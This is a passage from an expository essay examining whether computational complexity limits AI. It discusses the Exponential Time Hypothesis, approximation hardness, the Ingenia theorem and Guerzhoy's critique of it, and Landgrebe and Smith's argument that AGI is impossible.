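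To get firmer limits, theorists have often assumed the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi introduced in 1999. It concerns 3-SAT, the version of SAT in which each condition mentions three variables. The hypothesis is that for some constant c > 0, every algorithm needs at least 2^(cn) steps in the worst case. On 26 October 2026 OpenAI announced that one of its models had refuted it with an algorithm whose running time, apart from a polynomial factor, is

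$$2^{O\left(n\,\log\log n/\sqrt{\log n}\right)}$$

For any positive c, the exponent eventually falls below cn. OpenAI also published a proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. Fortnow had not verified the argument himself but thought it safe to assume that the Exponential Time Hypothesis was false. Enter.co's *OpenAI dice que su IA refutó la Hipótesis del Tiempo Exponencial* reported at the time of the announcement that no independent expert had yet validated the proof. Impagliazzo, Paturi and Ryan Williams of MIT had agreed to examine it.

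The gain is tiny at any realistic size. With base-2 logarithms and ignoring the hidden constant, the exponent is n times log log n/√(log n). That fraction is 1 when n is 65,536 and is still three quarters when n is about 18 quintillion. Anthropic published its own refutation within hours, and its paper states that the result has no bearing on solving formulas in practice, according to Tamindir's *Yapay Zekanın 27 Yıllık Bilgisayar Bilimi Hipotezini Çürüttüğü İddia Edildi* (2026). The algorithm also doesn't help with the travelling salesman problem, because translating that problem into 3-SAT creates too many variables.

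So the refutation hardly weakens step 2 as a description of today's exact methods, but it weakens any argument that treats a conjectured limit as established. Researchers had relied on this hypothesis in hundreds of papers.

### Approximation has limits too

Walsh concedes that much of complexity theory is about the worst case, and that AI relies on heuristics that often work anyway. But he replies that there are also "fundamental limits to the quality of these heuristics". He argues that some classes of problems will be too hard for even a superhuman intelligence to solve approximately. This is probably the sceptics' best reply, and theorems support it.

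One of these theorems has a short proof. Suppose roads connect some pairs of 100 towns, and a traveller wants a round trip that visits every town once using only those roads. Deciding whether such a trip exists is NP-hard. Now set a price of 1 for travel between two towns with a direct road, and 1,000 for travel between any other two. If the round trip exists, the cheapest tour costs 100. If it doesn't, every tour includes at least one journey priced at 1,000 and costs at least 1,099. A method that always came within ten times the lowest cost would return a tour costing at most 1,000 if the round trip exists, so we could use it to decide whether the trip exists. Replacing 1,000 with a high enough price rules out any other fixed factor in the same way. So if P ≠ NP, no polynomial-time method can come within a fixed factor of the cheapest tour for every list of prices.

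The problem is easier to approximate with ordinary distances, because going directly from one city to another is never longer than going through a third. With this restriction, Nicos Christofides and Anatoliy Serdyukov independently found a polynomial-time method in 1976 whose route is never more than 1.5 times the shortest length. Nobody improved this guarantee until 2020, and then only by 10⁻³⁶. The guarantee allows a route up to 50% too long, far more than the 0.0474% achieved on the world tour, because it has to hold for every possible map, including the worst.

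Some proven limits are also mild. Suppose a city wants to put cameras at as few junctions as possible while watching at least one end of every road, and no junction joins more than three roads. Gasarch notes on Computational Complexity that, if P ≠ NP, no polynomial-time method can guarantee to use fewer than 145/144 times the minimum number of cameras. This theorem rules out a guarantee of coming within 0.6% of the minimum, but not within 1%.

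A much broader limit comes from the Unique Games Conjecture, which Subhash Khot proposed in 2002. It concerns systems of equations of the form

$$x_i - x_j = b_{ij} \pmod p$$

where the remainders on division by p have to match. Suppose that some choice of values satisfies 99% of the equations. According to the conjecture, if p is large enough, it is NP-hard to find values that satisfy even 1%. *New series of proofs toward proving the Unique Games Conjecture* (2018) explains why theorists cared. If the conjecture is true, it identifies the best possible efficient algorithm for every problem in which the aim is to satisfy as many constraints as possible, such as the seating preferences of wedding guests.

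OpenAI released a proof of the conjecture, with a Lean version, among other manuscripts in October 2026. Aaronson (2026), in *More podcasts, conversations, talks*, reports that Dana Moshkovitz, a specialist in the field, has studied the proof closely with Khot and others and has lectured on it. If the proof is correct, Walsh is right that heuristics have fundamental limits, and for many problems we know what those limits are. But these are again limits on what a method can guarantee for every input, and a heuristic may do much better on the guest lists of actual weddings.

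### Codes, and most of the benefits of P = NP

The sceptic can point to encryption as an example of hardness that doesn't depend on rare inputs. A code that is hard to break only in the worst case is useless, because an attacker could read most messages. Computational Complexity (2020) summarises five possible worlds that Impagliazzo described in 1995 to separate these kinds of hardness. In the world he called Heuristica, NP problems are hard in the worst case but easy on average. In Cryptomania, two people can exchange secret messages over an open channel. Anyone who relies on public-key encryption assumes that we live in Cryptomania or, if we don't, that nobody can yet exploit that.

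Nobody has proved that this bet is safe. AI Frontiers' *AI Could End Encryption as We Know It* points out that encryption depends on the unproven assumption that some operations are easier to do than to undo, and that quantum computers could break most public-key encryption now in use. AI systems are also getting better at attacking codes. The cryptographer Matthew Green, quoted in Willison (2026), thought that unless AI undermines all the hard problems at once, this could be good news while the world is switching to new codes, since those that survive the attacks will deserve more confidence. After the Exponential Time Hypothesis fell, Williams asked OpenAI whether encryption was affected, and the company was reasonably confident that it was not.

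If the codes do hold, that would limit every machine, but it would be a poor candidate for a barrier to general AI because people can't break the codes either. It might not even limit a machine's power very much. Branwen describes how the American National Security Agency has got round encryption without solving the hard problem, by tampering with computers in the post and by obtaining keys through hacking and subpoenas.

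Fortnow thinks AI has already delivered much of what people hoped to get from P = NP. If P equalled NP and the algorithms were practical, computers could quickly find good schedules, short proofs and the simplest program that fits a set of data, but they could also break codes. Fortnow calls a world with most of the benefits and secure codes "Optiland". He wrote in *Respect the P v NP Problem* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that AI and other advances in computing had brought us there.

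His own predictions had been more cautious. In 2022 he dreamed of a system that could fill in the details of the informal proofs in one of his papers and verify them, but he thought it was a long way off. By November 2026 he wrote that AI models were finding the proofs themselves, and that "we are running out of examples" of real-world problems that still need P = NP. He asked what P = NP would let people do, outside codebreaking, that they couldn't already do by other means.

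This is an expert's impression, and nobody has measured how many of the benefits have arrived. Fortnow wrote in June that for every AI proof there were hundreds of problems on which AI had made no progress. He did not expect anyone, human or machine, to settle P versus NP in his lifetime. A practical algorithm for P = NP would work on every input, whereas an AI model that solves many problems can fail on the next one without warning. Still, if Fortnow's impression is even roughly right, the NP-hardness of a task is a poor predictor of whether AI will be useful for it.

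### Are machines and people under the same limit?

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, in a passage that Branwen quotes, notes that P ≠ NP would limit all classical digital computation, and plausibly human brains too. It therefore can't explain why machines would fail at something people do. He argues that to outdo people, robots would need only "imperfect heuristics better than the imperfect heuristics" that evolution gave us, not a fast method for every NP problem. A sceptic could answer that brains do something no classical computer can do, but NP-hardness doesn't support that claim.

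Step 3 also fails, because a common limit doesn't imply similar abilities. It would be nearly right if all agents used the same exponential method and differed only in speed, since extra speed then adds so little to n. Branwen replies that faster code, specialised chips and more hardware can multiply the problem size an agent handles, but this is too optimistic for truly exponential methods. A stronger reply is that some agents may have better methods. For example, the subset-sum problem is to decide whether some of n given numbers add up to a target. Trying every combination takes 2ⁿ steps. A cleverer program splits the list in half, works out all the sums each half can make, sorts them and looks for one sum from each half that together reach the target, which takes roughly 2^(n/2) steps. An agent that knows this method can handle lists about twice as long as one that doesn't, even though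 the number of steps grows exponentially for both.

The remaining steps are about how much a small advantage is worth. Suppose a delivery company keeps 3% of its revenue as profit. If better routes save it another 1% of revenue, its profit rises by a third. Small advantages can also accumulate. Branwen compares Magnus Carlsen at his peak rating of 2882 with Komodo, a chess program rated 3358. The standard formula gives Komodo an expected score of

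$$\frac{1}{1 + 10^{(2882-3358)/400}} \approx 0.94$$

per game. If there were no draws, Komodo would win 94% of games but about 99.8% of five-game matches. Top-level chess has many draws, so the exact figures are unreliable, but a longer match does favour the stronger player. Step 7 ignores the fact that people can copy software. Machines that never exceeded human ability on a single problem could still change the world if there were billions of them.

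### Intelligence has no agreed problem size

All of this assumes that complexity theory applies to intelligence. A tour has an obvious problem size n, but it is much less clear what n should be for a conversation. If n is the number of sentences, nobody has shown that the difficulty of conversing well grows exponentially with n, or even in any regular way.

*Computational Complexity as an Intuition Pump for LLM Generality* unintentionally illustrates the problem by comparing language models to insertion sort, which sorts a list by putting each item in its place in turn. Insertion sort can handle a list of any length, but it takes about n²/4 steps on average for n items. Sorting a billion items would take about eight years on our computer, while a better method needs about half a minute. A sceptic who says insertion sort will never sort a billion items is therefore wrong, but would be right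 to suspect that it is inefficient, and the remedy would be a better algorithm. We can say all this because a list has a length and we can count the steps, but intelligence has no equivalent of the list's length.

Walsh has the same difficulty with exponential growth in intelligence. He observes that growth that is exponential on one scale is linear on a logarithmic one, then assumes that a reasonable scale exists. The lack of a problem size doesn't show that general AI is feasible, since it also prevents anyone from proving that general AI takes little computation. A sceptic could choose a narrower ability with a natural size, such as making plans with n steps, but would then have to show that general intelligence requires this ability for large n and in the worst case. A proof about intelligence as a whole requires a mathematical definition of the task, and the one serious attempt to provide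 one is about the computation needed to learn to behave like a person.

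## Has anyone proved that human-level intelligence cannot be learned from data?

In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024), published in the peer-reviewed journal *Computational Brain & Behavior*, van Rooij, Guest and colleagues announced a formal proof that creating a system with human-like or human-level cognition is computationally intractable. Iris van Rooij is a computational cognitive scientist at Radboud University. The paper's central result, the Ingenia theorem, formalizes the claim that learning a general AI from data is infeasible.

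The argument has a sensible plan, which is to show that the task is intractable even for an imaginary engineer with better conditions than any real engineer has, and to conclude that the real task is at least as hard.

### Dr. Ingenia's task

The imaginary engineer, Dr. Ingenia, wants to build a human-like AI by machine learning. Dr. Ingenia can draw examples of human behaviour that contain no errors or sampling bias, and can use any learning method, including ones nobody has invented yet. The argument also assumes that human thought is a form of computation, so at least one program that behaves like a person exists. It further assumes that this program runs in polynomial time, so any difficulty must lie in finding it.

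They call the task AI-by-Learning. Given a number K and a way of sampling from a distribution D, Dr. Ingenia has to find a program of length at most K for an algorithm A. With probability at least δ(n), this algorithm must satisfy

$$\Pr_{s \sim D_n}\left[A(s) \in B_s\right] \;\ge\; \frac{|B_s|}{|B|} + \varepsilon(n)$$

The symbols have the following meanings:

- s is a situation, written as a string of n bits, so n measures how complex the situations are.
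- D is the distribution that supplies the examples, each of which pairs a situation with a behaviour. Dₙ is the version with n-bit situations.
- B is the set of all behaviours the machine could produce, and B_s is the set of those that a person might display in situation s. The formula treats the number of behaviours in B_s as the same for every situation.
- A(s) is what the algorithm does in situation s.
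- K is the longest program that Dr. Ingenia has the memory to store.
- |B_s|/|B| is the chance of hitting on a human behaviour by picking one at random.
- ε(n) is the margin by which A has to beat that chance, and δ(n) is the probability with which the learning method has to deliver such an A. Both may shrink as n grows, but no faster than 1/nᵈ for some fixed d.

(In the formula for sample complexity, ε and δ measured failure. Here they measure success.)

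Suppose n is 100, ε and δ are both 1/n², and a person might display 256 of the 1,024 possible behaviours in any situation. Picking a behaviour at random gives a human one 25% of the time. Dr. Ingenia's algorithm passes if it does so 25.01% of the time, and the learning method is allowed to fail to find such an algorithm 9,999 times out of 10,000. The bar is deliberately low, because if even this is intractable, then producing something that really behaves like a person must be too.

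### A problem that is known to be hard

The proof starts from a different problem, Perfect-vs-Chance, which has no special connection with people. Someone receives random examples, each consisting of a string x of n bits and a single bit y, along with a number k. They also receive a promise that one of two things is true:

1. Some efficient program of length at most k predicts y from x every time.
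2. No program of length at most k predicts y with a probability above

$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{2^{\,n^{a}}}$$

where a is a constant between 0 and 1. With n = 100 and a = 0.9, the extra term is about one part in 10¹⁹. So either some short program is always right, or every short program is practically a coin toss. The problem is to say which.

Hirahara (2022), in *NP-Hardness of Learning Programs and Partial MCSP*, proved that it is NP-hard to decide whether a short program fits a set of examples. In the case of his theorem where a program fits every example, the hidden rule is simple. It picks out some of the n bits in a string and answers 1 if an odd number of them are on. Given enough examples, such a rule can be found by Gaussian elimination, the textbook method for solving systems of linear equations. If n is 1,000, writing the rule down takes about 1,000 bits, one for each position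 to record whether it counts. The hard part is deciding whether these 1,000 bits have a pattern that would let a much shorter program do the same job.

### From one problem to the other

The proof is by contradiction. If someone had a polynomial-time method for AI-by-Learning, they could use it to solve Perfect-vs-Chance:

1. Treat each x as a situation and the matching y as the only human behaviour in it. There are two possible behaviours, 0 and 1, so picking at random succeeds half the time. Set K equal to k.
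2. Run the learning method on the examples to get a program.
3. Test this program on fresh examples and record how often it is right.
4. Repeat the last two steps many times and keep the best program.
5. If the best program is clearly right more than half the time, answer "perfect". Otherwise answer "chance".

Take n = 100 again, with ε and δ both equal to 1/n². If a perfect short program exists, each run of the learning method has at least a 1 in 10,000 chance of returning a program that beats a coin toss by 0.0001. The probability that 50,000 runs all fail is about 0.7%. Testing a program on four billion fresh examples measures its accuracy with a typical error of less than 0.00001, so the test is very unlikely to miss an advantage of 0.0001 or to show a false one. If no short program beats a coin toss by more than one part in 10¹⁹, the learning method can't return one that does. The number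 of runs grows only as n², and the number of test examples roughly as n⁴, so the whole procedure takes polynomial time.

A fast method for AI-by-Learning would thus yield a fast method for Perfect-vs-Chance, and through it for every problem in NP. That method would use random examples and occasionally give a wrong answer. So the theorem assumes that even programs allowed to make random choices and a few errors cannot solve every NP problem in polynomial time, an assumption written as NP ⊄ BPP. It implies P ≠ NP, and Guerzhoy describes both as widely believed but unproven. Van Rooij and colleagues call the task "provably infeasible", which is too strong because the proof is conditional, though few theorists would reject the condition.

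### What the authors conclude

Van Rooij and colleagues mainly argue against the claim that AGI is inevitable. They treat building an AI as a search through possible programs. They argue that anyone who says this search is bound to succeed in practice is claiming to have a tractable procedure for it, and the theorem shows that no such procedure exists. They conclude that any AI made within "the next few decades or so" is astronomically unlikely to be anything like a human mind, and they call systems that seem human "decoys".

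They apply the same conclusion to language, reasoning and perception individually, since each has to work in an unlimited range of situations. They also argue that building a mind piece by piece would not help, because if making the pieces and fitting them together were both tractable, making the whole would be tractable too.

The authors acknowledge that this seems to conflict with people's experience of current AI. They reply that the apparent likeness to humans disappears under rigorous testing, and that anyone who finds an AI very human-like has not tested it critically enough. They also maintain that existing systems do not meet even the low bar set in the theorem, and that AI will be wrong in exponentially many situations however much it improves.

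These last claims wouldn't follow even if the theorem did apply to human behaviour. The bar is so low that even a poor chatbot could clear it. There are more than 10⁷¹ ways to fill 50 characters with letters and spaces. If a trillion of them were suitable replies to some remark, a random string would be suitable less than once in 10⁵⁹ tries. A chatbot that gave a suitable reply once in a thousand tries would beat chance by a huge factor, and by more than 0.01 percentage points. The theorem concerns what happens as n grows, so one could answer that the chatbot's advantage would vanish in more complex situations. But a result about growth cannot show that a system fails at any particular size, including the sizes people deal with.

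An algorithm can also be wrong in exponentially many situations and still be right nearly all the time. If each situation is described by 100 bits, there are about 1.3 × 10³⁰ possible situations. If they are all equally likely, an algorithm that is right in 99% of them is still wrong in more than 10²⁸.

The argument about inevitability is better, but it proves less than intended. People who expect AGI soon mostly rely on trends and don't claim to have a procedure guaranteed to work. The lack of a guarantee is a good reason not to call AGI inevitable, but it is not a reason to think AGI is unlikely.

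### Two meanings of D

The most serious objection is to the proof itself. Guerzhoy (2024) argues in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that Achieving AGI Using Machine Learning is Intractable* that the letter D stands for two different things in the proof. His reply appeared in 2026 in *Computational Brain & Behavior*, the journal that had published the original paper.

Van Rooij and colleagues introduce AI-by-Learning with D as the distribution of human behaviour, but in their proof D is whatever distribution a case of Perfect-vs-Chance supplies. The theorem therefore depends on the requirement, stated in their appendix, that the learning method work "regardless of the distribution". The conclusion about human-like AI, however, depends on D being the distribution of human behaviour.

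If D can be any distribution that a program can sample quickly, the proof is valid, but AI-by-Learning is then just the general problem of learning a rule from examples, and the theorem is not specifically about intelligence. Theorists have known that some rules are infeasible to learn since Leslie Valiant founded the mathematical study of learning in 1984.

But if D is human behaviour, the contradiction disappears. A method might learn human behaviour quickly and fail completely on Hirahara's strings without contradicting the hardness of Perfect-vs-Chance. Guerzhoy thinks a method good enough to learn human behaviour probably would fail on arbitrary data, because human data are so highly structured. For example, photographs have objects made of parts, and chess players' moves obey the rules of chess.

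The argument from ideal conditions fails because of the same gap. Perfect data, free choice of method and a low bar make Dr. Ingenia's task easier than a real engineer's. If these were the only differences, the hardness of the ideal task would carry over to the real one. But the ideal task is also harder in one respect, because Dr. Ingenia's method has to be able to handle any possible distribution, while a real engineer's only has to work on one. The difficulty of the ideal task is therefore little evidence of how hard the real one is.

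### Is this picture dark?

Guerzhoy also shows that the proof's reasoning leads to an absurd conclusion. If one replaces "AGI" with "image recognition in ImageNet" throughout, the mathematical structure stays the same, and the result is a proof that learning to classify the photographs in ImageNet, a large labelled collection, is intractable. Neural networks have been learning to classify them well since 2012.

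An even simpler task shows exactly where the proof goes wrong. Suppose an engineer wants a program to learn from labelled photographs whether a picture is dark, meaning that its average brightness is below a cut-off the program isn't given. The program can compute the average brightness of each example and place its own cut-off at the brightest picture labelled "dark". It will make mistakes only on pictures between its cut-off and the true one. If more than 1% of all pictures fell in that gap, the probability that 300 random examples included none of them would be less than 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. So with 300 examples the engineer can be 95% confident that the program is right at least 99% of the time, and the program's calculation is trivial.

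Now let D be the distribution of pictures and their labels, and repeat the proof:

1. Suppose that a polynomial-time method exists for learning whether pictures are dark.
2. Give it the examples from Perfect-vs-Chance, treating each x as a picture and each y as its label.
3. Use the programs it returns to decide between "perfect" and "chance".
4. Perfect-vs-Chance is intractable, so no such learning method exists.

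But such a method exists, since the engineer has just used one. The mistake is in the second step. Given Hirahara's strings, the method returns a useless brightness cut-off, even if some short program predicts the labels perfectly. The third step therefore gives wrong answers, and there is no contradiction. No one claimed that a method for judging brightness would work on such strings, and people who hope to train a human-like AI haven't claimed that their training method would either.

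### Can the proof be repaired?

Guerzhoy thinks it conceivable that someone could make a repair by reducing a known hard problem to the learning of actual human behaviour, but he sees several obstacles.

**"Human-like" needs a mathematical definition.** A reduction cannot produce examples of human behaviour unless that behaviour is defined mathematically, and van Rooij and colleagues describe D only in words. Because complexity theory is about how the resources a problem requires grow with its input size n, the definition would also have to cover situations of every size, including those too long for any person to take in. It would also have to separate human-like behaviour from human-level ability. If B_s contains only what people actually do, a program that instantly multiplies two 50-digit numbers behaves unsuitably, because no person could do it. AlphaZero's best chess might be unsuitable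 for the same reason. A general AI in the usual sense only has to do the tasks that people do, and it can do them in a different way.

**The hard cases must be chosen fairly.** A defender of the theorem might say that human behaviour includes following instructions, that instructions can describe any algorithm, and that no learner can predict the outputs of some algorithms, so at least part of D would be as hard as the proof requires. Guerzhoy replies that choosing the data unfairly can make almost anything unlearnable. Suppose a person encrypts a string of digits with a one-time pad, which is a secret list of random digits. They add each digit of the string to the next digit on the pad and keep only the last digit of the sum, so 7 and 8 give 5. Without the pad, all ten results are equally likely, and no learner can predict them more than 10% of the time. But another person couldn't predict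 them either, so we can't conclude anything about intelligence from the learner's failure.

People also rely on pen and paper for long calculations because their working memory is small. If the training data include the written working for a long multiplication, a learner only has to master single-digit multiplication, addition and carrying. If the data include only the question and final answer, the task may be much harder, but also less natural. Guerzhoy adds that people may carry out only algorithms that are already known, or ones close to them. If the training data contained Python code for all of these, learning them would very likely be tractable. Someone defending the impossibility claim would therefore have to find a set of human behaviours that is unlearnable from realistic data and interesting in its own right.

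Another difficulty for this repair is that Dr. Ingenia's algorithm only has to beat chance on average. If people followed unlearnable instructions in 1% of situations, the algorithm could guess at random in those and still succeed through its performance in the other 99%. To make use of a hard subset, the proof would have to require better performance, and it would then no longer support the claim that even a very poor imitation of a person is intractable.

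**Some learners suit the data better than others.** Suppose a rule gives a yes-or-no answer for each of the eight settings of three switches, and a learner has seen seven of the answers. If every rule is equally likely, the eighth answer is equally likely to be yes or no, so no learner can predict it better than any other. Results like this are called no-free-lunch theorems, and they depend on the assumption that every rule is equally likely. Convolutional neural networks look for the same small patterns in all parts of a picture. This is a good inductive bias for photographs, where an edge can appear anywhere, but it would not help with arbitrary data.

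A proof that human behaviour cannot be learned from data would therefore have to show that no inductive bias suits human behaviour as well as this one suits photographs. Guerzhoy accepts that people may never find a good bias for training AGI. But whether learning from examples works at all depends on what our universe is like, so a claim that it must fail for human behaviour needs evidence about the universe as well as mathematics.

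The limit K on program length also causes trouble. Van Rooij and colleagues treat it as the memory available and remark that Dr. Ingenia can buy more. In Hirahara's hard cases, a little more memory is enough to solve the problem. With 1,000-bit strings and room for a program slightly longer than 1,000 bits, Dr. Ingenia could use Gaussian elimination to find which bits count. By a standard bound, about 7,000 examples would give at least 90% accuracy with 95% confidence. These cases are hard because the program must be very short, which people who train neural networks don't require.

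This part of the argument is probably easier to repair. Hirahara notes that learning is also hard without any limit on program length if certain cryptographic assumptions are true. Nobody has proved this from NP-hardness alone, and some theorems suggest that doing so would be very difficult. A proof based on the cryptographic assumptions would not depend on K, but its hard examples would be the outputs of something like a cipher, and it would still be unclear what ciphers have to do with human behaviour.

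### The theorem after Guerzhoy's reply

The original authors do not appear to have published a reply to Guerzhoy, and they continue to rely on the theorem. In 2026 van Rooij and Guest published *Combining Psychology With Artificial Intelligence*, which warns psychologists against mistaking AI systems for minds or for theories of the mind. They also want psychologists to realise that "AI systems cannot scale". According to Radboud University's announcement of the paper, *Psychologists shouldn't replace thinking with AI*, van Rooij cited the group's earlier research for the claim that AI systems can never be trained well enough to reach human-level cognition. She said that companies would not even get close with "astronomical levels of resources". The theorem does not support this claim, or the weaker one the group made in 2024, which was mostly about the next few decades.

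Much of their advice to psychologists doesn't depend on the theorem. Guest compares AI models with tide tables, which predicted the tides long before anyone understood what caused them. A system that predicted human behaviour perfectly might still explain nothing about that behaviour, which would be a good reason not to treat the system as a theory, even if it turned out to be easy to train.

Before the paper came out, the Dutch website Neerlandistiek (2024) reported on a talk in which van Rooij presented the theorem. The report worded it more carefully, saying that learning a model of human cognition from examples is NP-hard "without additional assumptions on the class of models". This leaves open that further assumptions could make the task tractable. But the most important assumption is about the data. Dr. Ingenia needs to know that the examples come from people and not from an adversary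 who has chosen the hardest distribution available.

### What a sound proof would need

A successful proof would start with a definition of human-level ability that covers situations of every size. It would then need a fast way to turn any case of a known hard problem into situations that people respond to, so that learning to match or predict their responses would solve the hard problem. The situations would have to matter to general intelligence. The learner would have to have the kinds of data real engineers have, including explanations and worked solutions, and be free to use programs longer than the shortest one that works. Even then, the result would depend on an assumption such as NP ⊄ BPP, and it would show how the required computation grows, but not that it is already too great at the level of complexity people handle.

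The Ingenia theorem does prove something narrower. Guerzhoy summarizes it as a proof that systems like today's language models cannot learn some functions, even though a program can generate examples of them in polynomial time. The proof covers every polynomial-time learning method. If NP ⊄ BPP, none of them can find a short program that beats chance in every case where a perfect one exists, so no such method will succeed on all data. This is a limit on universal learners, but people are not universal learners either and would do no better than machines on Hirahara's strings.

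Guerzhoy agrees with the original authors that nobody has proved that AGI is inevitable, and he doesn't claim to have shown that human-level ability is learnable. A sceptic who still hopes to prove that it isn't also has to explain how evolution, a physical process, produced human intelligence.

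## Do human brains show that there is no barrier?

A human brain weighs about 1.4 kilograms and uses roughly 20 watts, and with it a person can learn law, carpentry and Portuguese. People who reject the idea of a complexity barrier often point to this, since whatever exists can't be impossible. But someone who cites the brain may be making any of three claims:

- General intelligence can exist in a small physical object.
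- A computer could reproduce it.
- A feasible search could find a program that reproduces it.

Every living person is evidence that general intelligence fits in a small object, so the computation needed to run human-level intelligence can't be too much for all physical systems. If ordinary life required a search through 2¹⁰⁰ possibilities, brains would fail at it too. Brains also learn from a modest amount of experience, since a twenty-year-old has lived for only about 630 million seconds. But a newborn's genes give its brain strong inductive biases, and evolution took hundreds of millions of years to arrive at those genes. Children may be able to learn from so little experience only because evolution had already done a very large amount of search.

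### Can mathematics capture a mind?

The most direct attack on the idea that a computer could reproduce a mind comes from Landgrebe and Smith, in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*. Jobst Landgrebe is a scientist and entrepreneur, and Barry Smith is a philosopher. Both are materialists who accept that brains obey the laws of physics. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. An AGI would need intelligence at least comparable to a human's.
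2. The only way to engineer this is to emulate the human brain and nervous system in software.
3. An emulation requires a mathematical model that predicts the system's behaviour.
4. Nobody can build such a model of a complex system.
5. The human brain and nervous system are a complex system.
6. So AGI is impossible.

They compare AGI to a perpetual motion machine and think engineers will never match even a crow's general intelligence. The publisher says the core argument is unchanged in the second edition (2025).

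Landgrebe and Smith define a complex system as one that evolves, exchanges energy with its surroundings, behaves differently in different contexts and has no fixed set of possible states. A mechanical clock is merely complicated, and a few equations describe it well. In their October 2026 essay, they say their claim concerns the availability of models, not speed or hardware. Strictly, then, they do not describe a complexity barrier, because they think no amount of extra computing power would help.

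The formal part of their argument is about ergodicity. A process X(t) is ergodic if its average over one very long run equals its average over all possible runs:

$$\lim_{T \to \infty} \frac{1}{T} \int_0^T X(t)\,dt = E[X]$$

Rolling a die is ergodic in this sense. One person who rolls it 10,000 times and 10,000 people who each roll it once will both average about 3.5. A process is non-ergodic if the long-run average doesn't exist or can differ from the average over all runs.

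Landgrebe and Smith take an example from the physicist Ole Peters. In each round of a gamble, a player's wealth is multiplied by 1.5 or by 0.6, with equal probability. The average factor is (1.5 + 0.6)/2 = 1.05, so wealth seems to grow by 5% a round. But a player who wins and loses equally often multiplies their wealth by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9 every two rounds, or by √0.9 ≈ 0.95 per round. Suppose many people start with £100 each. After 100 rounds the typical player has 52 pence, but the expected average is about £13,000 because a few extremely lucky players have nearly all the money.

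Machine learning uses error on training examples to estimate error in use. The estimate is reliable only if both sets of examples come from the same distribution. Landgrebe and Smith argue that because human intelligence and its environment are non-ergodic, the distribution in use will always differ from the one in training, so good results in training don't guarantee good results in use.

They are right about the guarantee, but a learner can succeed without one if the rule it learned still holds in the new situations. Suppose a program trained only on sums of numbers with up to five digits has to add two ten-digit numbers. The distribution has changed completely, but the program will succeed if it has learned to carry and fail if it has memorised answers.

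Non-ergodicity is also a different problem from a changing distribution. In the gamble, wealth is non-ergodic, but the odds never change, and anyone who watches a few hundred rounds can estimate them. The gamble even becomes ergodic if one instead records the logarithm of each round's growth factor, which averages about −0.053 both for one player over time and across players. Landgrebe and Smith concede that real complex systems are less regular than this gamble. Their case therefore depends on the claim that human life lacks recurring patterns that a model could capture, which is much harder to believe. Grammar, gravity and the habits of shopkeepers all have such patterns, and Landgrebe and Smith themselves accept that language models have captured most of correct syntax.

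### Universal networks and simulated physics

Defenders of AGI have two theoretical replies, and the 2026 essay is partly an answer to them. One reply uses the universal approximation theorem. According to the theorem, neural networks with a single hidden layer can approximate any continuous function on a closed, bounded set of inputs as closely as desired. If intelligent behaviour is a function from inputs to outputs, a large enough network can represent it.

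Landgrebe and Smith answer that the theorem does not show that training would ever find this network. They add that the theorem covers fixed functions on limited domains, whereas new kinds of situation keep arising in nature, and that there may be no stable function to approximate. The point about training is correct, and it turns the dispute into one about learning. The point about stability is weaker, because a function can take the whole conversation so far as its input. The right reply to "Are you coming?" changes from one conversation to the next, but the same function can give the right reply in each.

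The other reply uses the Church-Turing-Deutsch principle, which the physicist David Deutsch proposed in 1985. According to this principle, a universal computer can perfectly simulate any finite physical system. Deutsch had a quantum computer in mind, because ordinary computers can't do this for quantum systems in the strict sense he intended. A brain is a finite physical system, so a computer could simulate one.

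Landgrebe and Smith make three objections:

- The principle is a conjecture about physics that nobody has proved.
- To run the simulation, someone would need the equations and the exact starting state of about 10²⁶ interacting particles, as well as the environment with which the brain exchanges energy and information.
- Even a perfect simulation would only reproduce one possible course of events, and it would not predict what an open environment does next.

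The objection about particles is a good one. Storing one byte per particle in a brain would take 100 trillion terabytes, and a full quantum description on an ordinary computer would take vastly more, because its size grows exponentially with the number of particles. This is a real complexity barrier, but only to simulating a brain particle by particle.

The objection about a single course of events seems mistaken. If a simulated brain received new sights and sounds and responded as a person would, it would be generally intelligent even if nobody could predict its responses, because people are generally intelligent and we can't predict their responses either.

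### Impossible, or not yet possible?

William Rapaport is a computer scientist and philosopher at the University at Buffalo, where Smith also works. In *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?* (Rapaport, 2023), he reviewed the book's first edition. He thought it confused the claim that we know of no mathematical method for modelling complex systems in the way AGI would need with the claim that no such method can exist. The book's conclusion requires the second claim, but in his view its evidence supports only the first.

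The standard example of mathematical impossibility is the halting problem. Alan Turing showed that no program can correctly decide, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop, because such a program would lead to a contradiction. Rapaport notes that the book cites this result to illustrate its notion of impossibility, but that it offers no comparable proof about complex systems.

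Landgrebe and Smith anticipate the suggestion that mathematicians may find new methods. They answer that such a discovery would have to be more far-reaching than the calculus of Newton and Leibniz, and that Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg thought it would never come. Rapaport calls this an appeal to authority and adds that hunter-gatherers could not have imagined calculus. He also found that the book's source on complex systems is a textbook in which Stefan Thurner and colleagues reject the view that such systems are incomprehensible and describe them as "algorithmic".

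The newer essay has the same ambiguity. Landgrebe and Smith still call AGI mathematically impossible, yet when they discuss simulation they defend the "in-practice unobtainability of relevant models". Something unobtainable in practice may become obtainable when methods change, as happened with computer chess and speech recognition.

Their claim also has to allow for partial models, which exist for nearly everything. They count all of inanimate nature as complex, so they can't mean that mathematics is useless for complex systems. Engineers design aircraft even though nobody can calculate a turbulent flow exactly. Rapaport borrows the physicist Frank Wilczek's example of a balloonist, who would gain nothing from a description of every atom in the balloon because most of it would be a distraction. He argues that a mind, too, has to ignore most of the world to act in it. So an incomplete model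 can be good enough, and the open question is how good it has to be.

Landgrebe and Smith come closer to a complexity barrier in a passage that Rapaport quotes from the book, where they argue that even approximate models of complex systems must fail because their results "deviate exponentially from reality". This can be true of long-range forecasts. Suppose the error in a weather forecast doubles every two days. To forecast 20 days further ahead with the same accuracy, meteorologists would have to measure today's weather about 1,000 times as precisely, and about a million times as precisely for 40 days. More resources would therefore extend the forecast only a little.

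But people can't make such forecasts and don't need them. A driver looks, steers and looks again, so her errors have little time to grow, and she doesn't have to work out where every car will be in an hour. Rapaport objects to the book's requirement that self-driving cars be as reliable as a mathematical proof, since human drivers aren't. He would compare the total number of serious accidents involving self-driving cars with the total for human drivers.

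### Brains face the same world

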